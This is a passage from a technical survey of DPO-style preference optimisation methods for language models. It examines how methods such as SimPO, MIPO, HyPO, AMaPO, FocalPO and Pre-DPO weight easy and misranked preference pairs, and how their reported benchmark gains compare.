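Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit comments, where the preferred comment has more upvotes despite being posted later. By summed log-probability, GPT-2 ranked 35.2% of the training pairs correctly, and the much more capable Gemma 7B ranked 35.5% correctly. If these figures measured how well the models judge quality, they should differ more. They seem to reflect a property of the dataset instead, probably the difference in length between the two comments.

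Length doesn't explain everything. Normalisation mostly lifts the accuracies from below chance to around chance, so many pairs remain misranked by either measure.

When a pair is misranked mainly because of length, ranking it correctly by summed log-likelihood may be a bad goal. Chen and colleagues observe that the pairs hardest for Pythia-2.8B to learn are much longer than the easy ones. In one of the hard pairs, described earlier, the chosen response is a paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Suppose the short reply has a log-likelihood of −5. For a 300-token answer to match it, the tokens would need an average log-likelihood of −0.017, or a typical probability of about 98%. A model that confident would write nearly the same paragraph every time. The model could instead rank the pair correctly by making the polite reply extremely unlikely, but that reply would be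 a good answer to many other messages.

Subtracting the reference margin avoids much of this problem. The policy and the reference model both assign low likelihoods to long responses, so most of the effect of length cancels in Δθ − Δref. DPO can therefore reward the policy for making the paragraph more likely than it is under the reference model, even if the paragraph remains less likely than a two-word reply. Without the reference term, the effect of length would not cancel, and the pairs with the largest length differences would receive the most weight.

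Length normalisation is another possible solution, but a deployed model doesn't sample from length-normalised likelihoods. Better rankings by that measure therefore don't guarantee that the model will generate the better response more often.

### Wrong labels

A reference model may also disagree with a label because the label is wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open preference datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response had the higher reward in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth dataset, which contains only coding problems, had fewer disagreements between label and reward, possibly because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful explanation.

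The inconsistent pairs don't establish that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes errors of its own, although a second one gave broadly similar results. Human annotators also disagree about as often, with agreement rates of 68% and 72%. Many of the inconsistent pairs are probably close calls, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. Under the Bayesian view, close calls justify only small gains, so heavy training on them would be wrong even if each label were defensible.

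How much this matters for hard pairs depends on how well the reference model judges quality. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong and the reference picks the truly better response at a fixed rate, regardless of whether the label is wrong:

| Reference picks the better response | Wrong labels among pairs ranked "correctly" | Wrong labels among pairs ranked "wrongly" |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 21% | 29% |
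| 80% of the time | 8% | 57% |

For example, if the reference model's accuracy is 80%, it disagrees with the label on 35% of pairs. The reference is wrong on 15% of all pairs in this way, and the label is wrong on the other 20%. If a method trained harder on the pairs where they disagree, most of the extra training would go to pairs with wrong labels. At 55% accuracy, close to the length-normalised figures above, these pairs contain only slightly more wrong labels than the rest.

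Label noise is therefore a serious objection to training harder on misranked pairs if the reference model ranks responses well, and otherwise a modest one. In the easy pairs that Chen and colleagues examined, the chosen response was usually clearly better, which fits the idea that doubtful labels are more common among hard pairs. But they examined only a few extreme cases.

Djuhera and colleagues also report that wrongly ordered pairs degrade performance. They built a mixture, UltraMix, by removing noisy or redundant pairs from all five datasets. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and outperforms it on key benchmarks. They also considered prompt quality and task type when selecting pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to cleaner labels alone.

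### Better rankings and better answers

Even when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly and the label is right, correcting the ranking may not improve what the model writes. If the two responses in a pair have log-likelihoods of −150 and −140 under the policy, the model will almost never produce either one, so reversing their order has no direct effect on its answers. Any benefit has to come from training's effect on other responses. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, and they note that a model could learn to classify preference pairs very well without writing good text.

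One experiment compared ranking accuracy with win rate in Pythia-2.8B, trained on HH-RLHF. At several points during a DPO run, the model answered 500 prompts from the training set, and a GPT-4 judge compared its answers with those of the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense, and a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline in win rate.

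The runs that scaled the reference term showed a similar pattern. With a scale of 1.25 or more, which gives the reference model more influence than in standard DPO, the models stayed closer to their starting point, and ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With a weaker reference term, the models moved further away and the two measures diverged. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

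This is evidence against weakening the reference model's influence just to correct more rankings, but it comes from one small, old model and one dataset. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The scale changed the reference term on every pair, including those the reference model already ranked correctly. Some of the damage may have come from unnecessary updates on those pairs, and a method that intervened only on misranked pairs might avoid it.

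## Methods that push harder on pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

Most methods that train harder on misranked pairs keep DPO's logistic loss and change only the target, the policy margin at which a pair's weight is 1/2. With target T, the loss on a pair is −log σ(β(policy margin − T)), and the weight is σ(β(T − policy margin)). DPO sets T to the reference margin. A higher T on misranked pairs gives them more weight at the start and makes that weight fade later.

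### SimPO: one target for every pair

The simplest way to raise the low targets is to stop using a reference model, as Meng, Xia and Chen did in *SimPO* (2024). Their loss uses the length-normalised policy margin F, which is the chosen response's average log-likelihood per token minus the rejected response's. It also has a margin m that is the same for the whole dataset:

−log σ(βF − m)

The weight is σ(m − βF), so every pair has the same target, m/β. Because per-token margins are small, SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO. A difference of 0.3 per token between two 200-token responses is a difference of 60 in total. *SimPO* reports better results for Llama-3-Instruct with β = 10.

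With β = 10 and m = 3, the target is 0.3. An easy pair that starts at F = +0.3 has a weight of 0.5, and a hard pair that starts at F = −0.3 has a weight of 0.998. If both margins rise by 0.3, the weights fall to 0.047 and 0.953. A length-normalised version of DPO would weight the two pairs equally both before and after the rise.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference model. Such a model gives every token the same probability, so every response has the same average log-likelihood and the length-normalised reference margin is zero for every pair. On this view, SimPO is length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference model and an added margin.

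Without a real reference model, the ratio m/β alone determines when training on a pair fades. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on pairs whose responses had similar rewards (low gap) and on pairs whose rewards were far apart (high gap). GPT-4 judged the results:

| Data | β | m | Target m/β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
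| Low gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Low gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| High gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the best margin depends on the reward gaps in the data. The collapse in the first row may have a simpler cause, which is the high target. At a target of 3.0, the weight stays above 1/2 until the chosen response's tokens are typically about 20 times as probable as the rejected response's. The weight hardly fades, so the loss resembles the unweighted objective that produced meaningless text in the original DPO experiments. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two kinds of data differ in β as well as in their reward gaps.

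With m = 0, raising β lowers the weight of easy pairs and raises the weight of misranked ones. For example, an easy pair at F = 0.5 has a weight of 0.076 at β = 5 and 0.007 at β = 10. Fan and colleagues therefore describe β as a filter that removes pairs the policy already ranks well.

### MIPO: a partial return to the reference

Jang wanted to keep the reference model's influence on easy pairs and reduce it on hard ones. The method, Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO), uses the same margin F as SimPO but sets the target from K, the length-normalised reference margin:

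−log σ(βF − β log(1 + e^K))

When K is large, log(1 + e^K) is close to K, and the loss is nearly that of length-normalised DPO. When K is very negative, the target is close to zero. Jang explains the method through these two extremes, but moderate values of K behave differently. At β = 10:

| K | Target | Starting weight | Gain at which the weight is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.85 | 0.996 | 0.55 |
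| −0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9998 | 0.85 |

Both pairs start with almost full weight, so at first MIPO treats them alike, as DPO does. But the hard pair must gain more than the easy pair before its weight halves. After a gain of 0.7 per token, the easy pair's weight is 0.19 and the hard pair's is 0.82. For two responses of 200 tokens, that gain is 140 in total, so the difference in weight may appear only late in training.

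For K near zero, log(1 + e^K) is approximately 0.69 + K/2, so in this range MIPO is close to SimPO with a fixed margin of 0.69β, plus half the reference margin. In Cho's terms, MIPO sets the scale of the reference term to half of β.

In Jang's test on held-out pairs, DPO widened the gap between easy and hard pairs. MIPO raised the average margin clearly in the bottom fifth of pairs and only slightly in the top fifth, as intended. But MIPO directly trains the length-normalised margins that the test measured, so length normalisation could explain part of the improvement. The test didn't include SimPO, which would have shown how large that part is.

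### HyPO: no target below zero

Yuan and colleagues keep DPO's summed log-likelihoods and change the target only where it is negative. Their loss, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), is

−log σ(β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)))

A pair that the reference model ranks correctly has the same weight as in DPO. For a misranked pair, the target margin is zero instead of Δref. In the paper's example of premature satisfaction, with Δref = −3, Δθ = −1 and β = 1, the weight is 0.731 instead of DPO's 0.119.

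At the start of training, HyPO's clip can at most double a misranked pair's weight, because DPO gives every pair a weight of 1/2 and no weight can exceed 1. At β = 0.1, pairs that the reference model misranks by margins of 3, 20 and 50 start with weights of 0.574, 0.881 and 0.993 under HyPO. The clip has a larger effect later in training. When the policy's margin reaches zero on a pair the reference model misranked by 50, the pair's weight is still 1/2 under HyPO but only 0.0067 under DPO.

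The gradient-flow model of a single pair gives the resulting change in training time. With a target of zero, a pair with a reference error of g needs g + (1 − e^(−βg))/β units of time to reach a correct ranking:

| Reference error g | DPO, β = 0.1 | HyPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | HyPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 84 | 29 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 1,524 | 60 | 115 | 89 |

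The clip makes a very large difference to badly misranked pairs at β = 0.1 and a small one at β = 0.01.

HyPO also changes where training should end, because the gain that the raters' votes justify is now added to max(0, Δref) instead of Δref. At β = 0.1, a three-to-one vote takes a pair from −20 to +11, a gain of 31, while the same vote moves an easy pair by only 11. Equal evidence therefore no longer produces equal gains. HyPO also keeps pushing hard on pairs that are misranked only because the chosen response is long. The VPN pair from HH-RLHF, with a reference error of about 458, would keep a weight near 1 until its long chosen response was almost as likely as the two-word reply. Yuan and colleagues concede that the method may also amplify wrong labels.

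HyPO and MIPO are closely related. Yuan and colleagues also give a smooth version of their clip,

T(x) = c + (1/τ) · log(1 + exp(τ(x − c)))

where x is the reference margin, c is the lowest target and τ controls how sharply the function bends. As τ grows, T(x) approaches max(x, c). With c = 0 and τ = 1, it is MIPO's log(1 + e^x). For summed margins of +20 and −20, this function gives targets of almost exactly 20 and 0, the same as HyPO's. For per-token margins of +0.3 and −0.3, it gives 0.85 and 0.55. The two methods therefore behave differently mainly because MIPO applies the function to much smaller numbers.

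### AMaPO: a target from the current batch

Deng and colleagues set their targets by comparing each pair with the others in its batch. They start from four cases, where r is the scaled policy margin (βF in SimPO) and m is the margin that the loss subtracts from it:

| Policy's ranking | r against m | Update | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | r ≥ m | small | ideal |
| correct | r < m | large | overfitting |
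| wrong | r ≥ m | small | underfitting |
| wrong | r < m | large | ideal |

DPO can produce all four cases, because its margin βΔref can be positive or negative. SimPO's positive margin rules out underfitting but not overfitting.

Their method, Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization (AMaPO), uses SimPO's loss with a margin that differs between pairs. Let μ be the mean of r in the batch and s its standard deviation. The margin takes two steps to compute:

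1. Calculate a = max(0, μ(μ − r)/s), which is positive for pairs below the batch mean, provided that the mean itself is positive.
2. Set m = 0 if a = 0, and m = βe^a if a is positive.

The weight is σ(m − r). With β = 3 (roughly the best value tested), μ = 0.3 and s = 0.9, a pair with r = 0.9 has no margin and a weight of 0.29. A pair with r = −0.9 has a margin of 4.48 and a weight of 0.995.

The second step makes the weight jump at the batch mean, since e^a is already 1 when a is barely above zero. In this example, the weight is 0.43 for a pair just above the mean and 0.94 for one just below it, although the policy ranks both correctly. AMaPO can therefore still produce what Deng and colleagues call overfitting.

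When the batch mean μ is negative, the formula gives easy pairs more weight than hard ones. With μ = −0.3, the pair at r = 0.9 has a weight of 0.97, and the pair at r = −0.9 has a weight of 0.71. μ could be negative early in training, because models before preference training often rank only about half of the pairs correctly by length-normalised likelihood. Once training has raised μ above zero, the method favours hard pairs as intended.

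Deng and colleagues report these ranking accuracies on held-out UltraFeedback pairs:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 69.7% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 64.7% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 79.2% | 84.5% | 84.0% |

On average, AMaPO scores 6.9 points above DPO but only 0.4 points above SimPO. Nearly all of the improvement over DPO therefore comes from length normalisation and the absence of a reference model, which AMaPO shares with SimPO. The adaptive margin helped more on unfamiliar responses, where AMaPO led SimPO by an average of 3.2 points. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better response has the worse style, AMaPO scored between 15.9% and 25.4%, far below chance. It scored about 2 points higher than SimPO for three of the starting models and 2 points lower for the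 fourth.

### An added margin and a penalty

Yang and colleagues leave DPO's reference margin in place and subtract a further margin. They add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for a larger margin on the preference pairs, with a strength λ, and derive the loss

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − m), where m = λ(1/πref(y_w | x) + 1/πref(y_l | x))

Yang and colleagues call their method Constrained Preference Optimization. The weight starts at σ(m), which is above 1/2 for every pair, but m stays the same when the two responses are swapped. Suppose the reference log-likelihoods are −57 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one in a correctly ranked pair, and the reverse in a misranked pair. Both pairs have the same m, and their weights remain equal for equal gains. The loss raises every target and so corrects more misranked pairs, but it doesn't give them more weight than correctly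 ranked ones. Yang and colleagues use "hard pairs" to mean pairs in which both responses are unlikely.

The margin m would also be enormous if it were computed from the probabilities of whole responses. At λ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments, m would be about 3 × 10²⁵ for the two pairs above, and the weight would never decrease. The experiments probably used per-token averages instead. If both responses have an average log-likelihood of −1 per token, m is 1.36 and the starting weight is 0.80.

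A second version of Yang and colleagues' method, which they did not test, requires a minimum margin c on each pair. Its target is Δref + (1/τ) · log(1 + exp(τ(c − Δref))), which equals T(Δref), the smooth version of HyPO's clip. The two papers therefore derive the same loss in different ways.

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third response to each pair. This is the reference model's greedy answer, which it produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. The loss on a pair becomes

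DPO loss + λ · max(0, −Δθ) · penalty on the greedy answer

The penalty lowers the likelihood of the greedy answer only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and in proportion to the error. It doesn't change the weight on the pair, which still shrinks as in DPO. The greedy answer may also be good, and Sun leaves open when to penalise it and when to preserve it. Because Δθ is a sum over tokens, pairs with a long chosen response can receive the strongest penalties. An error of 458 gives a penalty about 150 times as strong as an error of 3.

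### How much comes from the target

These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for each method and its baselines:

| Method | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPO | Mistral-7B-Base | 15.1% | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| MIPO | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 43.6% |
| HyPO | Mistral-7B-Base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| HyPO | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
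| AMaPO | Mistral-7B-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| AMaPO | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Added margin | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 25.1% | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Greedy-answer penalty | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% | 46.4% |

Every method beats DPO in its own paper, but the DPO scores vary widely for the same starting model. Mistral-7B-Base scores 15.1% after DPO in two papers and 22.6% in a third, above MIPO's 22.0%. Jang took the DPO and SimPO win rates in the table from SimPO's developers because Jang's own runs scored lower. Deng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, yet their DPO scores are identical to the ones Jang took. The data, decoding and judge can each shift the results. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with its length-normalised variant while developing Apertus 1.5, and they warn that their ablation scores are comparable only within a single table.

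Within each paper, SimPO is a more informative baseline than DPO for MIPO and AMaPO, because it has length normalisation but no adjustment for individual pairs. MIPO is 0.6 points above SimPO in one comparison and 1.1 below in the other. Both differences are within the usual noise of AlpacaEval, so adjusting the target by half the reference margin has no visible benefit over a fixed target. Jang also reports a larger gain over DPO, from 25.1% to 34.1%, for Llama3-8B-Instruct trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but reports no SimPO result for that setup. RainbowPO, which combines length normalisation with a mixture of the usual reference and a constant margin, also scored about the same as SimPO. Its average length-controlled win rate was 35.3%, against 35.6% for SimPO, in the four setups that Yuan and colleagues tested.

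HyPO's gains are larger. Yuan and colleagues report a relative improvement over DPO of 41.2%, averaged over twelve ratios from two benchmarks and four starting models. Low scores strongly influence such an average. The largest relative improvement, 76%, comes from an Arena-Hard win rate that rose from 7.9% to 13.9%. The average gain is 8.9 points.

The full method also includes two changes besides the clip. It uses a model already trained with SimPO as the reference, and it subtracts a constant of 10 from every relative margin, which the paper calls a home advantage. An ablation on the two Llama-3 models removed these additions, averaging length-controlled and raw win rates:

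| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 41.0% |
| Without the home advantage | 39.5% |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | 36.9% |
| Without either, clip only | 36.8% |
| Standard DPO | 32.1% |

The clip alone accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points, and the additions account for the other 4.2. SimPO's average in the same setups is 36.5%, so clipping the negative targets and removing the reference model worked about equally well. The ablation didn't include DPO with the better reference and the home advantage but without the clip, so it doesn't measure how much the clip adds once those two changes are in place.

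In a separate experiment, HyPO and DPO started from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model and used identical training settings. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 60.4% for HyPO and 55.9% for DPO. On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's, which is more than three standard errors above 50%. This experiment is the cleanest evidence that a higher target on misranked pairs helps, although it includes only one training run of each method. Training took 7.1 hours for HyPO and 7.2 for DPO.

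Yang and colleagues tested the clip independently on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own loss. They give no DPO score for the same setup and judge, so we can't tell whether clipping improved on DPO there. Still, the gap suggests that the best way to help misranked pairs may be to raise all targets, including those of easy pairs.

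The added margin itself improved little on DPO with an ordinary reference model, by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.7 on Arena-Hard. The advantage was much larger with the reference models that Yang and colleagues had deliberately trained on rejected answers:

| Share of data used to damage the reference | DPO | Added margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

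With the added margin, the share of training pairs that had improved on the reference but were still ranked wrongly fell quickly, while many pairs remained misranked under DPO. This fits the idea that DPO stops pushing too early when the reference model is poor. But a policy that starts from a damaged model has to move further, and stronger training on every pair would help it do that. DPO with a smaller β or more training would be a useful comparison.

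AMaPO's ablations show mixed results on whether easy pairs should get a margin. When Deng and colleagues removed the rule that sets the margin to zero for pairs at or above the batch mean, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3% with Llama3-8B-Base but rose from 46.1% to 48.6% with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the highest score in that ablation. Removing the exponential scaling and the normalisation by the batch's spread lowered the win rate to 20.7% for the Base model and raised it to 47.2% for the Instruct model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, the complete method did best on the Instruct model, scoring 7.2 against 6.7 to 7.0 for the reduced versions.

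Sun reports scores 2.3 points above the best baseline for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.3 points above it for Gemma-2-9B. On the Llama model, the best of three forms of the penalty reached 46.4%, while the weakest reached 41.4%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Making the penalty proportional to the ranking error gave only 1.2 points more than a constant penalty on all misranked pairs. Sun did not test a penalty on every pair, so the benefit of restricting it to misranked ones is unknown. Sun also chose the best settings by their scores on AlpacaEval itself, which tends to inflate the winning score.

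### Comparisons by outsiders

New methods usually look better in the papers that introduce them, partly because their developers know best how to tune them. Two studies compared many DPO variants without introducing one of their own. SimPO is the only method from this section that either study included.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on preference pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The variants included FocalPO, which shifts training toward pairs the model already ranks correctly. No variant was significantly better than DPO, with which the model solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

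The first result rules out very large improvements on this task, but not gains of the size that most of the methods above report. Li corrected the significance threshold for the number of comparisons, and DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a variant needed a lead of roughly 6 points to be significant. One variant led by 4.1 points, which fell short.

SimPO's poor result may reflect its settings. Li lists β = 0.1 for the experiments and m = 0.5 for SimPO, which puts the target at a per-token margin of 5. An easy pair at F = +0.3 then starts with a weight of 0.615 and a hard pair at −0.3 with 0.629, and neither weight fades much during training. At these values SimPO barely distinguishes between the pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO had the highest score, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, so the settings can't be the whole explanation. (The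 lead over DPO is small for a test of 1,319 problems.)

The choice of loss also mattered much less outside the training task. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores on GSM8K differed by 19.3 points across five training methods, but scores on MATH, a harder set of problems, differed by only 0.5 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method more thoroughly, on tasks closer to those in the papers above. They trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on UltraFeedback, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates in each setup, while Yuan and colleagues tried two of each. After tuning, every method, including SimPO, performed similarly to DPO or worse. This suggests that SimPO's lead of 3 to 6 points in the HyPO experiments is partly due to a DPO baseline that was not optimally tuned.

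The biggest factor in their results was whether a loss compares the two responses with each other or raises the chosen one's score and lowers the rejected one's independently. Pairwise losses, which make the comparison and include DPO, SimPO and IPO, did better. MIPO, HyPO, AMaPO and the loss with an added margin are also pairwise. If the finding extends to them, careful tuning of DPO would remove much of their reported advantage, but no outside group has yet run that comparison.

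## Methods that push harder on pairs the model finds easy

HyPO and AMaPO respond to DPO's low correction rate by pushing harder on misranked pairs. The low rate can also support the opposite remedy, because training on pairs it rarely corrects may be wasted effort or may even harm other pairs. Several methods therefore reduce the weight of difficult pairs or drop them, but they disagree about which pairs are difficult.

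### A bell-shaped weight

*FocalPO* takes this reasoning from Chen and colleagues' results. It adapts the focal loss, a method from computer vision that multiplies the usual loss −log p by (1 − p)^γ, so that examples a model already classifies confidently count for little. FocalPO reverses the emphasis. Let p = σ(β(Δθ − Δref)) be the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the recorded preference. The loss on a pair is

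−p^γ · log p

The factor p^γ is close to 1 when p is large and approaches 0 when p is small. An earlier version with the factor (1 − p)^(−γ) often made the gradients undefined.

To find the pair weight, let z = β(Δθ − Δref) and differentiate the loss with respect to z. Since p changes at the rate p(1 − p), the product rule gives a weight of

p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

With γ = 0 this is DPO's weight, 1 − p. The experiments used γ = 0.05. They also included a control with the original focal factor and γ = 1, which stresses pairs with a low p. At β = 0.1, the weights are:

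| Gain since the reference | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Control, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 1.000 |
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.580 | 1.020 |
| −22 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 1.017 |
| −10 | 0.731 | 0.640 | 0.793 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| +10 | 0.269 | 0.261 | 0.134 |
| +30 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

FocalPO's weight follows a bell-shaped curve. By the paper's own formula, the curve peaks at an implicit reward gap of z = −2.2, although the paper places the peak near zero. At that peak, a pair's margin has fallen by 22 if β = 0.1 and by 224 if β = 0.01. A pair whose margin has fallen somewhat therefore still gets more weight than one whose margin has grown. FocalPO differs clearly from DPO only on pairs whose margin has fallen a lot.

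FocalPO's reported gains over DPO are large for such a small change. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 48.2% to 54.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% with Mistral-7B. The raw win rates rose by only 2.3 and 1.5 points. SimPO reached 53.7% and 21.5% on the length-controlled measure, so FocalPO leads it by about one point, which is within the benchmark's usual noise. On the GSM8K math problems, FocalPO scored 2.8 points below DPO with the Llama model and 1.2 points above it with Mistral.

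The control did worse than DPO, which *FocalPO* takes as evidence against stressing misranked pairs. But the control's γ was twenty times as large as FocalPO's. As the table shows, the control also halves the weight of pairs that have gained 10 and cuts that of pairs that have gained 30 to a tenth. It may have done poorly because it stopped training on improving pairs too early. A control with γ = 0.05 would have been a fairer test.

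FocalPO's result also doesn't directly contradict methods that act on the reference margin. Its p depends on implicit reward, so every pair starts with p = 1/2 and a weight of 0.466. The earlier easy and hard pairs, with reference margins of +3 and −3, both gained 2, so they get the same weight of 0.424. Chen and colleagues' finding concerns rankings by likelihood instead. A single loss could clip negative targets as HyPO does and also apply FocalPO's factor.

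*FocalPO* also counts SimPO among the methods that reduce the emphasis on misranked pairs, although SimPO gives those pairs more weight than DPO does. The two descriptions are compatible. With β = 10 and no added margin, SimPO would give a weight of 0.047 to a pair with a per-token margin of +0.3 and 0.953 to a pair with a margin of −0.3. An added margin of 3 raises these weights to 0.5 and 0.998, so the misranked pair has about twice the weight of the other instead of about twenty times.

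### A trained model as the reference

Pre-DPO changes the reference model but keeps the DPO loss. Pan and colleagues first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. They then run DPO on the original SFT model with the same data, using the trained model as the reference. They call this reference a guide because it contains information about the model that training on these pairs produces.

The second run no longer starts with equal weights. Suppose the first run raised a pair's margin by G. The guide's margin is then Δref + G, while the policy starts again at Δref, so the starting weight is σ(βG). At β = 0.1:

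| Gain in the first run | Starting weight | Target if the SFT margin is −3 | Target if the SFT margin is −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.731 | +7 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | −2 | −19 |
| −5 | 0.378 | −8 | −25 |

Pre-DPO thus favours pairs on which the first run made progress. The SFT model's ranking matters only if easy and hard pairs gained differently in that run. The guide can even help a misranked pair. A pair that starts at −3 and gained 10 in the first run now has a positive target, so its weight stays above 1/2 until well after the policy ranks it correctly.

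Pan and colleagues tested Pre-DPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by an average of 2.5 points over the method that produced the guide, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.6. Many of the AlpacaEval gains were small, but all eight comparisons showed an improvement, ranging from 1.1 to 5.0 points. Seven of the eight Arena-Hard comparisons also improved.

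Longer training doesn't explain the improvement. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, DPO's win rate was 36.3% after one epoch and 35.2% after two, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3% with the same compute as two epochs of DPO.

A weaker pull towards the SFT model might explain some of the gap. If three in four raters prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1 in both runs, the optimal margin in the first run is 11 above the SFT model's, and the optimal margin in the second is 11 higher still. A single DPO run with β = 0.05 would have the same optimum as the second run. Pan and colleagues tuned β for their DPO baselines, but the best value for both base models was 0.005, the lowest they tried, so an even smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

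In *sDPO*, a forerunner of this idea, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) divide the data into chunks and train on them in sequence. The model from each step becomes both the reference and the starting policy for the next, so every pair starts each step with a relative margin of zero and the same weight, 1/2. They trained the 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR model on about 12,000 pairs from one dataset and then 60,000 from a version of UltraFeedback. The first step raised the mean reference margin on the UltraFeedback pairs from −38.6 to −25.1, before the model had trained on any of them.

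The stepwise method averaged 74.3 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.7 for DPO on all the data at once. This gain seems to come from presenting the easier dataset first. When Kim and colleagues divided the data at random, the average was 72.6, so updating the reference model had no visible benefit by itself.

Kim and colleagues also warn against the kind of reference that Pre-DPO uses. After training on UltraFeedback, their model had a mean margin of 84.4 on those pairs, which they see as a sign of overfitting. If a model like that were the guide, its margin would have risen by 123 on the average pair. At β = 0.1, most pairs would then start with a weight close to 1, so the weights would hardly differ between pairs. At β = 0.01, the same gain gives a starting weight of 0.774.

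In Pan and colleagues' experiments, however, using a guide trained on the same data as the model did not hurt results. They split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each. On one half, DPO reached 11.6%, while Pre-DPO reached 12.9% with the guide from the other half and 13.9% with the guide from the same half. On the other half, all three results were within 0.3 points of each other.

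Kim and colleagues considered restarting from the original model at every step, as Pre-DPO does, but rejected this because the loss began much higher. A high initial loss does not by itself indicate a problem. A pair on which the guide gained 10 starts with a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.693 only because the policy begins 10 below its target.

### Leaving out difficult pairs

Data selection goes further and gives some pairs no weight. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, call a pair difficult if a model is slow to learn it from other pairs. They hold the pair out of a DPO run and record the step after which its implicit reward gap stays above 0.4, which at their β of 0.01 means a gain of 40 in the log-probability margin between the two responses. Tracking this for a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so in practice they train on half the data and measure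 the DPO loss on the other half, averaging over three models for each pair. The rankings from the two measures had correlations of about 0.93, and the order of pairs was similar across random seeds, training subsets and models.

By this definition, a pair is difficult if updates on other pairs lower its margin or do little to raise it, whether or not its reference margin is negative.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 27.1% with Mistral-7B and 24.9% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them in order of difficulty, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the harder half. However, Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from SimPO's developers and chose the 50% cutoff using results on the same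 AlpacaEval prompts.

Difficult pairs might lower performance because their labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, Argilla-7K, and performance still declined when training reached them, so they concluded that label noise isn't the main cause. This test is weak because reversing every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% of the difficult pairs had wrong labels before, 70% would have them afterwards. A better test reversed only the labels that disagreed with a reward model's rankings, and this improved DPO by just 0.3 points with Mistral-7B and 0.9 with Llama-3-8B.

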